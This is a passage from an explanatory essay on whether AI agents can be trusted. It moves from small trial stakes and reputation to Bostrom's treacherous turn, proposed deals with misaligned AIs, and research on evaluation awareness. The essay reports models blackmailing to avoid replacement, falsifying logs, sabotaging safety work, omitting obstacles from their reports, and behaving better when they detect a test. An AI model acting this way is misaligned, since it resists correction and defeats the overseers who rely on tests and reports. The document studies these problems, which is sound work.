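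OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that OpenAI had scrapped the previous update so it could establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access. Like a payment gate that works regardless of what an agent promises, that measure doesn't depend on the models behaving well.

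A new version needs its own tests. OpenAI's safety report for the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether they improved on the shelved model. OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being evaluated, which makes good results harder to trust.

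### Whether being trusted changes the agent

In the two-trial calculation, a trial measures the agent without changing it. With people, however, being trusted can change how someone behaves. Philosophers call it *therapeutic trust* when one person trusts another in order to make them more trustworthy. The term goes back to H. J. N. Horsburgh's 1960 article *The Ethics of Trust*. In Carter's example, someone going away for the weekend leaves the house in the care of a 16-year-old nephew instead of a reliable friend, hoping the responsibility will do the nephew good.

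Philosophers disagree about whether this is really trust. Carter discusses three views:

- Pamela Hieronymi thinks that full trust requires believing that the other person will come through, so leaving the house to the nephew while doubting him falls short.
- Karen Frost-Arnold thinks it is enough to plan as if he will come through. Carter objects that someone who buys extra insurance is planning for failure but can still be trusting.
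- Karen Jones thinks that the uncle or aunt need only hold that the nephew ought to do it. Carter replies that people often think this about reliable friends too, so it can't be what makes trust therapeutic.

Carter says this deliberate kind of therapeutic trust aims to build trust through the other person's success. For this to work, the nephew has to look after the house, and his doing so has to strengthen the relationship. A task can be too hard or too easy to achieve this. For example, a teenager who successfully looks after a small cactus for a weekend is unlikely to build much trust.

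Carter also describes conditions that such trust needs in order to work. In one example, a teenager called Diane babysits after a recent trauma has closed her off from trusting anyone. In a second version, she is open to trust in general but has a grudge against the person who hired her, and she does the job for the money. She takes good care of the children in both cases, but being trusted does nothing for the relationship. A kept promise therefore doesn't show that trust made any difference.

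Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, explains why trust can work better than threats when the trusted person accepts it. That person may see the trust as a reason to be reliable, and this reason can survive changes that would make a threat useless. But Simpson argues that trust should normally follow the evidence.

W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James replied that this is too strict, because some facts come about only if somebody believes in them first. A person who refuses to believe that a new acquaintance likes them, and stays distant until there is proof, may prevent the friendship from forming.

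James's argument gives the company little reason to skip the trials. He allowed belief without sufficient evidence only when the evidence can't settle the question and the choice can't wait. The company can gather more evidence, and would lose at most a weekend's gain by waiting. It can also act without believing the promise. In the trust game, the second player can reciprocate only if the first sends money, but the first can send it while doubting that any will come back.

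The company's belief could affect the ledger only if it changed something the agent responds to. To raise the share of faithful agents from 90% to 95% on its own, therapeutic trust would have to make half of the unfaithful agents faithful.

### Applying therapeutic trust to an AI

Something similar could arguably work with an AI agent, even if the agent doesn't feel gratitude or loyalty. A language model responds to the text in its working memory, including any message in which the company says it trusts the model's judgement and any record of promises the model has already kept. A model trained on human writing might continue the pattern of keeping its promises.

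The effect, if it exists, would arguably also be fragile. In ordinary use, a model's parameters don't change between Tuesday and Saturday, so the trial can affect the agent's later behaviour only through what it leaves in the agent's memory or files. Like the first version of Diane, a new instance without that record can't be affected by Tuesday's trust. If the agent kept its promise on Thursday partly because it could see that it had kept one on Tuesday, wiping its memory on Friday would leave the company with an untested agent.

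A trial could also make the agent less reliable. The agent might learn which invoices the company checks, or conclude from a tolerated mistake that approvals don't matter much. So the company should decide before the trials what the agent will remember of them, and not change this for the weekend.

There is little evidence on either side. In the ten-round games that Shi and colleagues ran, models became more reliable over time in some games and less reliable in others, but the researchers didn't vary how much trust the models received. The models were also reacting to several things at once, including payoffs and the other players' moves.

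Research on people has the same difficulty separating the effect of trust from other motives. The second player in the trust game might return money because the first player trusted them, or because they like to share. Ashraf et al. describe studies that compare the trust game with a dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. If people share just as much in the dictator game, where nobody has trusted them, then being trusted isn't why they return money in the trust game.

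A comparable experiment with AI agents would give many copies of one agent the same account and the same unapproved invoices. Half of the copies, chosen at random, would also receive a message saying that the company trusts them. The message should not mention whether anyone will check the payments, because an agent might respond to that rather than to being trusted. If the two halves broke their promises equally often, the company could treat its trials as measuring whether agents keep their promises without affecting whether they do.

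If trust did make a difference, the company would have to choose between a trial that measures the agent and one that improves it. A trial meant to measure the agent should risk as little as possible and leave it unchanged. But if Carter's point about the cactus carries over, improving the agent would require giving it a responsibility large enough to matter.

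## Building trust from small stakes to large ones

Each of the company's trials so far put the same $500 at risk, but people who don't know each other well usually raise the stakes as they go. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) describes a professor who moves to a new city, picks a dentist at random and has a minor procedure done before any major work. Firms seem to do the same abroad. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models how a firm in a developed country looks for a supplier in a less developed one, and *Starting Small* cites later evidence from Rauch and Watson that starting small plays a part in such relationships.

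Raising the stakes can expose agents that repeated small trials would miss. Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 agents are faithful. Of the 100 unfaithful ones, 25 would pay any unapproved invoice of $500 or more, 25 only those of at least $2,000, 25 only those of at least $8,000, and the last 25 only when they can reach the full $38,000. Three trials at $500 catch only the first 25. An agent that passes is 92.3% likely to be faithful, and a company that grants access after three passes loses about $1,060 per agent on average. Trials at $500, $2,000 and $8,000 catch 75 of the 100. An agent that passes these is 97.3% likely to be faithful, and the company gains about $590 per agent on average, even after its larger losses in the trials.

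### Dividing a large promise into small ones

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), explained why it helps to divide a promise into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does too. Whoever gives second can save $1 million by cheating, so neither wants to go first. If they take turns giving $10,000 instead, each can test the other's good faith by risking only $10,000, and cheating would end an arrangement that both still want. No later instalment protects the last one, but cheating then saves only $10,000.

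Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side expects future agreements worth more than the gain from cheating on the current one. He suggested that two parties with a major issue to settle should first negotiate minor ones for practice, so each can see that the other understands the long-term value of good faith.

The payment job is easy to divide. The company can open the account for an hour, then an evening, then a night, and raise the limit each time. Other promises can't be tested in stages. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but needs a way for the prisoner to commit himself to silence. The kidnapper can't release him a little at a time. An agent that asks for the administrator password puts the company in a similar position, because the password gives access to everything at once.

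Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* presents a mathematical model of two partners, neither of whom knows whether the other is the cooperative type. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate with or betray the other. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and it quickly becomes clear which type each partner is. Two cooperative partners can build a relationship this way however pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

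A grant summary on Grantome explains that the types can separate because a partner who wouldn't benefit from long-term cooperation may prefer to cheat early, while the stakes are low. It gives the example of arms treaties, which countries usually reach in phases because one huge agreement would be disastrous for a country that kept it while the other cheated.

Whether a bad partner cheats early depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose an unfaithful payment agent plans to misuse its access once. Before each new step, there is a 10% chance that it will lose the access anyway, perhaps because of a model update. If it can take $500 now or $1,000 at the next step, waiting is worth $900 on average, so it waits. It would take the $500 only if the next step were below about $556. To get this agent to cheat early, the company would have to raise the limit by less than 11% at a time, which means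 more than 40 steps from $500 to $38,000. Doubling the limit reaches $38,000 in seven steps, but at every step the agent does better by waiting. An agent with no risk of losing its access would wait in either case.

The company would also have to keep to its schedule, though after a month of good results it will be tempted to skip a few steps. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that partners still start small under a strong condition about renegotiating their arrangement, but the types of partner separate more slowly than in the other model.

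### How small the first step should be

A first step can be too small for the company to learn anything from it. In an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, anonymous pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma twice, with ten tokens to divide between the rounds. In each round, a player could keep that round's tokens or send the partner three times as many. Pairs earned the most when the first round had about a third of the stakes or slightly more.

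When the first round is smaller, people who will defect later give up less by cooperating now to win their partner's trust. More of them cooperate, so the partner learns less from first-round cooperation. In the extreme, according to Andreoni and colleagues, that cooperation becomes cheap talk.

Players also cooperated more when they had chosen the split themselves than when the experimenters had set the same split. Making a sensible choice may signal an intention to cooperate. An agent that asked to start with a $500 limit might likewise seem cooperative, but an unfaithful agent could easily make the same request.

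The company's $500 trial is only about 1.3% of the combined stakes of the trial and the weekend. For the trial to make up a third, the company would have to risk $19,000 on it. The best proportion depends on the participants, so the company shouldn't copy it from an experiment on people. But if $500 is trivial to the agent compared with weekend access, the company may learn almost nothing from the trial.

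An opening stake can also be too large. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* models an agent that stops caring about its reputation if the first stake is high enough compared with later ones. Someone who already doubts the agent then won't hire it. In this model, the person hiring does best by starting with small stakes.

### When it pays to cash in a reputation

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies what happens when someone must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The person being judged then has a reason to build a reputation by being accurate and useful. This can sustain a long arrangement without a binding contract, but an adversary would tell the truth only until a lie was worth more than continued trust.

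Suppose that future trust is worth 10 to an unfaithful agent, that breaking a promise ends the trust, and that the stakes double at each step:

| Step | Gain from breaking the promise | Value of future trust | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Keeps it |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Keeps it |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | Keeps it |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | Keeps it |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | Breaks it |

The agent keeps four promises and breaks the fifth. The fifth stake is larger than the first four combined, so the people relying on the agent lose more than they would have if it had broken the first four promises instead.

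A faithful agent would have the same record after four steps. In the payment example, suppose that every unfaithful agent behaves well in small trials because weekend access is worth much more to it than $500. All 1,000 agents then pass, and 900 of them are faithful. Each kept promise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that an agent is faithful stays at 90% however many trials it passes. Granting access still loses $2,000 on average.

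If only some of the 100 unfaithful agents were this patient, enough small trials would remove the others. The trials could bring the company past 95% only if 47 or fewer of the 100 were patient.

If the company kept every stake below 10, the agent in the table would keep its word. But the company doesn't know that the threshold is 10, and the threshold can change. If the agent learns on Friday that another model will replace it on Monday, future trust is worth nothing to it, and it gains by taking even the smallest stake.

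A player can also build a reputation for honesty rather than for any particular action. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player who does this by announcing an intended action before each encounter with a new opponent. A payment agent with such a reputation could pay an urgent invoice without approval and keep its reputation, as long as it told the company beforehand. But the company would still have to ask when a false announcement would be worth more to the agent than its reputation.

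### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about developers who confine an AI to a closed environment and let it out after seeing it behave well. An AI with harmful aims would also behave well in confinement, because it needs the developers' trust to get out. Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for the point at which such an AI, having cooperated while it was weak, becomes strong enough to turn on people and succeed. A more intelligent AI might behave better during the tests because it would better understand that it needs to earn trust.

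Bostrom added that a treacherous turn doesn't require a plan to deceive. An AI might sincerely pursue the goal its developers gave it, then become capable enough to find a way of achieving it that nobody wanted. This AI resembles the payment agent that sincerely misjudges itself.

As an AI becomes more powerful, people have less to give it or withhold from it, so their trust is worth less to it. The problem is therefore worse than in the table, which fixes the value of future trust at 10. If that value fell from 10 to 8, 6 and then 4 while the stakes rose from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the breach would come at the fourth step instead of the fifth.

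Bostrom's argument doesn't show that well-behaved AIs are usually waiting for an opportunity. Someone who starts out 99.9% confident in an AI can stay that confident after it passes its tests. But if the main worry is AIs that behave well while they wait, that confidence has to come from something other than the tests.

### Paying an AI to keep its word

If future trust were worth 20 instead of 10 to the agent in the table, it would also keep its fifth promise. Several researchers propose changing incentives this way for AIs that may be *misaligned*, meaning they have aims their developers didn't intend.

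Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a hypothetical misaligned AI in 2028 called CoCo-Q. CoCo-Q is too weak to take over, so it does most of what people ask and quietly sabotages safety research when it is unlikely to get caught. Its developers never find out, and a more capable successor takes control. Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this.

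The developers would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could have it spent on a cause it favours, for example, or on computing time to reflect on its own values, as long as the spending did no harm. The AI could offer several things in return, some of which are much easier to check than others:

| What the AI could offer | When people could check it |
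|---|---|
| A demonstration that it can hide its reasoning | At once |
| Security holes it knows about | At once |
| Its best work on safety research, without sabotage | Partly at once, fully only later |
| Not trying to take over | Mostly in retrospect |

Redwood Research limits the proposal to "early" AIs, which have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect a more capable model to replace it, possibly one with different aims. It could help that successor take over and hope for a reward, but it can't negotiate with the successor the way it can with people, because the successor doesn't exist yet.

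The AI has its own break-even point. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 1% chance of controlling all of them. It would do better to accept a guaranteed payment of more than 1% than to take that chance. If it thinks people are only 25% likely to pay, it needs an offer of more than 4%. An AI with an 80% chance of taking over would want more than 80% even if it trusted people completely, and no company could deliver that. But an AI that wants something modest might accept far less than its chance of taking over would suggest.

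### Checking the promise years later

Because people couldn't immediately check much of what the AI had promised, Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay invested until the world is stable. Investigators with better tools would then examine the stored model, its conversations and its actions. They would try to determine whether it had sabotaged its work, withheld useful ideas or attacked the company, and payment would depend on what they found.

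This delayed check gives the AI a reason to comply only if the AI expects the later investigation to succeed and cares about rewards that far in the future. It doesn't help anyone decide whether to rely on the AI today. The payment company can read its ledger on Monday and use the result for next weekend's decision, but these developers would have relied on the AI for years before getting a result.

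Some researchers therefore prioritise exchanges that both sides can complete and check quickly. For instance, an AI might reveal a flaw it had hidden in a set of safety tests and be paid immediately. Neither side has to believe a promise about the distant future. The exchange can also work if the AI's aims vary from one conversation to the next, because no other copy has to honour it. By contrast, a promise not to take over would have to bind every copy for as long as they run.

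Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small deal that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried with Claude 3 Opus. They tested whether the model would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment shows that an offer can affect what a model does, but not that payment was the reason.

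Paying for evidence of misconduct could also encourage it. Transformer points out that an AI might see an offer of $5,000 for each proof of past scheming as a reason to scheme and save the evidence. An AI with nothing to confess might invent something. Redwood Research suggests paying only if the AI really was scheming and is able to help, so somebody has to verify the confession.

People who favour deals also disagree about when to pay. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, is willing to set a precedent now with small, harmless payments, such as a $100 charity donation at Claude's request, but would withhold large resources from AIs until the world is much safer. One commenter on the proposal would be wary of even a small donation to a charity he didn't know, in case it served a long-term plan of the AI's.

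### Why the AI has to trust people

In these deals, the AI usually does its part first and people do theirs later, so the AI has to judge whether they will keep their promise. Schelling points out that a company's legal "right" to be sued gives it the power to make promises, because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it if they had no recourse when it broke its word. An AI can't sue its developer, so the developer can't use the courts to make its promise believable to the AI.

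To get around this, Nardo proposes that the developer sign ordinary contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. If the AI kept its side of the deal, the developer would owe these people the payment, and they could sue for it. Each would also promise the AI to spend the money as it wished. No court would enforce that promise, and Nardo now thinks most of the credibility would come from the character of the people involved, not the legal arrangement. Redwood Research's foundation would similarly require the AI to trust the trustees more than the developer.

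Both arrangements assume that the AI knows they exist. But a developer controls what its model sees and could show it a contract that nobody signed. Developers also have good reasons to invent situations. They test whether a model will steal, sabotage or lie by telling it that it has the opportunity, and they can learn more by varying the situations. An AI offered money for evidence of its own misalignment may therefore reasonably suspect another experiment.

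Suppose developers make 99 fake offers for every real one, and the AI can't tell them apart. It should then give any offer a 1% chance of being real. A promised $4,000 is worth $40 to it on average, while a confession might lead to retraining whether or not the offer is real. The AI can't distinguish a faithful developer from a deceptive one, just as the payment company can't distinguish the two kinds of agent.

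### Honesty policies

Lukas Finnveden proposes a remedy in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. Developers would decide in advance when they will always be honest with AIs, announce this, and keep to it. He thinks that invented test situations are too valuable to give up altogether, so he suggests three narrower policies that developers could combine:

- They would not deceive AIs about deals, or put them in invented situations that closely resemble a deal.
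- They would choose a particular string of text and never lie to an AI in a conversation that contains it.
- They would compensate an AI that had harmed its own interests by helping people, especially if people had deceived it.

Finnveden applies the first policy to past experiments. The *Sleeper Agents* study included an experiment that closely resembled a deal, and the researchers didn't follow through when the model confessed. He advises against repeating this. He thinks Greenblatt set a good precedent by keeping the main commitments to Claude, but notes that the original prompt still contained false statements about Anthropic's training. Finnveden would like future experiments to include a disclaimer specifying which statements the model can count on.

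The second policy depends on controlling who can use the special text. A developer could filter it out of everything users type. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic key scheme that a language model could check without external tools, which somebody could tamper with.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops this into rules a company could adopt. A pair of tags would mark statements the company guarantees to be honest. The company would log every authorised use of the tags, have a compliance officer review the log each quarter, and train its models to recognise the tags. False tagged statements could still appear in the text used for a model's initial training, since people on the internet will discuss the tags and get things wrong. The company could also test some models with false tagged statements if it had no other way to make them safe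 against every possible input, but it would have to teach those models not to rely on the tags.

Some test models wouldn't know about the policy, or would believe that a different company had made them. Under Forethought's draft, the company must not make false offers of cooperation to these models, even without the tags. The draft is much less firm on compensation. The company would state an intention to compensate AIs and save the data it would need to do so, but would make no binding commitment until it had worked out the details.

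These rules leave room for other kinds of deception. The payment company could falsely tell its agent that Tuesday is the agent's last day, to see whether it cheats when future trust no longer matters. This would probably be allowed outside the tags because it isn't an offer of a deal. But an agent that knew about the practice would have less reason to believe the next such notice.

An AI would also need evidence that its developer follows the policy. Forethought hopes that public discussion will leave evidence in the training data, and that advanced models will be able to tell real discussions from fabricated ones. This is plausible, but it is uncertain because the developer selects the data.

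Even a long record of honesty wouldn't fully assure the AI that a developer will keep its word, because a developer can also exploit a good reputation. A company that has honoured a hundred small deals might break the next one if it owed the AI an enormous payment. Small, prompt payments help, as Schelling's instalments do, because neither side ever has much to gain by cheating.

### When the AI outgrows its promise

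On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject a more ambitious kind of deal, in which people would let an AI grow into a superintelligence and it would in return devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. They argue that once the AI was that powerful, nobody could punish it for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to give up the resources.

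They don't expect it to keep the promise out of honour either. In their account, people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a precise sense of when reputation matters. AI training is unlikely to produce the same general dislike. Even human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist them.

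The deal can fail even when both sides badly want it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI and its developer two months before a reckless competitor builds a superintelligence that would destroy them both. Even if the AI could bind itself, the developer couldn't distinguish a real commitment from a lie, a delusion or a mistake, because people can't check an AI the way FairBot checks its opponent's code.

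The AI might also make its promise sincerely and still fail to bind the more powerful AI it becomes. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to adults who don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. A model update on Saturday raises a small version of the same problem for the payment company.

People who favour deals mostly accept this objection, but say they have weaker AIs in mind. Nardo describes the intended partners as "Claude-5 or -6, not -100 or -1000". Finnveden doubts that deals would help much against an AI that already has a good chance of taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people.

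The deals also differ in who goes first. In the deal that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, people hand over power first and the AI repays them later, when it no longer needs them. In most of the exchanges that Redwood Research proposes, the AI works or confesses first and people pay afterwards. Once the AI has pointed out a security hole, a stronger version of it can't take that information back. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection still applies to a promise never to attempt a takeover, because the AI would have to keep that promise as it became more powerful. Redwood Research hopes that a stake in a future under human control would give the AI a reason to do so, but a payment that attracts an AI with a 1% chance of taking over may not be enough once the chance is 50%.

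The reply also assumes a period when an AI is capable enough to offer something valuable but not yet strong enough to take over. Redwood Research admits that it's unclear when an AI stops counting as early. It guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can do AI research and development without people. If AIs passed through that period in a few weeks, developers might not have time to make even one small deal and see whether the AI kept it.

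## When the AI can tell a test from the real case

An agent that is waiting for higher stakes behaves well in a small trial because it would gain little by cheating. In a staged test, an agent might also behave well because it notices that the payment system is a copy or that someone is grading it. The company would then learn how the agent behaves in tests, but not how it will behave over the weekend.

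In the staged test on Friday afternoon, 90% of faithful agents and 30% of unfaithful ones held back the unapproved invoice and reported it, so a pass raised the probability that the agent is faithful from 80% to about 92%. If half of the unfaithful agents recognise the test and always pass, while the other half still pass 30% of the time, 65% of unfaithful agents pass overall. The likelihood ratio then drops from 3 to about 1.4, and a pass raises the probability only to about 85%. If every unfaithful agent recognised the test and passed, a pass would count slightly against the agent, because one in ten faithful agents fails.

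An AI system shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Many researchers also use the term when a system merely notices a test, even if its behaviour doesn't change.

The dependence can be deliberate or accidental. An agent that wants weekend access might conclude from the invented suppliers that it is being tested, and hold back the invoice for that reason. Another agent might have picked up the habit of paying long-standing suppliers without checking the register. Invented suppliers have no payment history, so the habit never shows, even though the agent has no idea that it is being tested. The company can expose this habit by adding a supplier with a long history to the test. The agent that wants access would hold back that supplier's invoice too, as long as it still recognised the test.

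### What passing a test can prove

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result that covers both kinds of agent. Applied to the payment company, it goes as follows:

1. The company lists its hypotheses about the agent. Each one specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in every possible situation, including those the company will never test.
2. The company runs a finite test, so it sees the agent's behaviour only in a limited set of situations.
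3. The agent receives some signal that is correlated with being in a test, such as the wording of its instructions or the format of the invoices. The signal can be unreliable, and the agent doesn't have to understand it.
4. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every tested situation, given the signals that occur there, but different behaviour elsewhere.
5. Both hypotheses then give every possible test record the same probability, so no way of scoring the record can favour one over the other.

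Two hypotheses are *indistinguishable* under a test when every result the tester could observe has the same probability under both, and so a likelihood ratio of 1.

For example, suppose one agent holds back every unapproved invoice, and another holds them back unless the company has paid the supplier before. If the company tests them with 1,000 unapproved invoices from invented suppliers, both agents hold back all 1,000. Testing 10,000 more of these wouldn't show the difference between the agents, but one unapproved invoice from a supplier the company has paid before would.

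The proof starts from the probability of a test record, which is the product of the probabilities of the tester's actions and the agent's responses, averaged over the signals the agent might receive. If the two agents respond identically in the test, these factors are equal, so any given record is equally probable with either agent.

The fourth step already contains much of the conclusion, because the theorem assumes that such a pair of hypotheses exists. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce the bad one. The two payment agents also don't need a signal about testing in order to differ, only a kind of invoice that the test left out. With a signal, they can treat an invoice alike in the test and differently outside it, so testing more kinds of invoice doesn't necessarily help.

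Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. In the deployment layouts, they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut wherever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs of each agent in each setting, they failed at these rates:

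| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The careless agent did slightly better in the test, but the difference is no larger than chance would produce. These figures follow from how the agents were designed, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens. The paper's demonstration with a small language model likewise shows only that a model can behave as required in a test and differently outside it.

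According to Santos-Grueiro, tests still find faults and put limits on how an agent behaves in the range they cover. Good behaviour in a test does not imply deception. The result also depends on the agent being flexible enough to respond to context, as language models are. But a tester can't treat a pass as proof that the agent would behave the same way everywhere.

The company needs only a probability above 95%, not proof. Passing a test doesn't change the relative probability of two indistinguishable agents, but it does rule out unfaithful agents that would have failed. How much the company gains from a staged test therefore depends on how many unfaithful agents respond to signs of testing, which the theorem doesn't address.

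### How researchers count awareness

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) divides the existing methods for detecting whether a model recognizes a test into three groups. Researchers can ask the model whether an interaction is a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs of this awareness in its internal activations.

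Developers mostly report the second kind of measurement, usually with another language model as the judge. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes the instructions for one such judge, which rates awareness from 1 to 7. A remark that the situation seems like a test scores 5. To score 7, the tested model must reason about the test's purpose in a way that clearly shapes its response. Comments about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" also count as awareness.

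OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used this approach in a 2025 study of OpenAI's model o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) revisit the result in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI. For the 2025 study, researchers gave alignment tests to versions of o3 from one stretch of its training, in which the model practised difficult tasks for reward before any safety training. One tested whether the model would falsify logs, and another tested whether it would claim to have finished an impossible programming task.

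The share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training tasks were alignment tests. On tests of its capabilities, the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't started to call everything an alignment test. Although its awareness increased, misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common in many of the tests.

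Incentives also affected what the model wrote. In one test, the model learned that scoring too high on some questions would stop its developer from deploying it. Remarks about being evaluated became more common during training, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. If the payment agent never mentions testing while it sorts harmless invoices, that may be weak evidence of what it notices when access depends on the result.

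Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any awareness it doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues report the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

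Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt the model to consider something it hadn't thought about during the task. The true rate for Opus 4.6 could therefore be well below 45.5%, but we can't safely assume it is as low as 2.3%.

The log-falsification test raises the same problem. Between the end of that stretch of training and o3's release, reasoning about grading or oversight dropped from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about the test.

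Evaluation awareness doesn't seem to be limited to one developer's models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic itself disclosed that an outside evaluator had declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results seemed unreliable.

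### Whether models act on what they notice

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It cites another in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities.

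In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models handled email for a fictional company and learned that they were about to be replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone far more often when it said it thought the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. This comparison can't establish that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't choose which runs would make the model suspicious. Whatever made a run look artificial might also have made blackmail less attractive.

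Changing only what the model is told is more informative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in a test that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. It compared the ordinary prompt with one that added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

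Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on a wider set of these tests, cheating in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice gave it a standard programming task that had an exploitable flaw, it cheated. In the post, peralice calls these findings very tentative. The experiment covered a single environment and only one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling prompt change from an earlier post. Only one task served as the comparison with ordinary work. The added line may also have acted as a hint to behave well, which would make the result weaker evidence of what Fable 5.2 does when it works out for itself that it is in a test.

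An OpenAI study found a difference in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, they wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

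The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

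The payment company could lose a good agent this way. Suppose it adds a note to the register saying an approved invoice is under dispute and must not be paid. A faithful agent that suspects a trick might ignore the note and pay, though it would have obeyed the same note on an ordinary Sunday. The failure is then weaker evidence than the company thinks, as a pass is when an unfaithful agent recognises the test.

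The company can't correct for these effects with a fixed adjustment, because recognising a test made Fable 5.2 look better and OpenAI's six models look worse. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A staged test might therefore help the company choose between two agents even if it poorly estimates how often either would break its promise.

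### More realistic tests

An agent can't respond to a difference it can't detect, so the obvious approach is to make tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. If the new model uses a tool, another language model simulates the tool's output.

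Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information the agent has about which one it is in)

The difference is the largest gap between the probabilities of any outcome in the two settings, and the information is measured in natural units. A closely related limit is easier to apply. Suppose tests and real cases are equally common, and an agent making the best use of everything it sees could correctly identify which it was in with probability *q*. The difference can then be at most 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 50%, the agent can only guess, so it must behave the same way in both. If *q* is 55%, its behaviour can differ by up to 10 percentage points, and if *q* is 90%, by up to 80.

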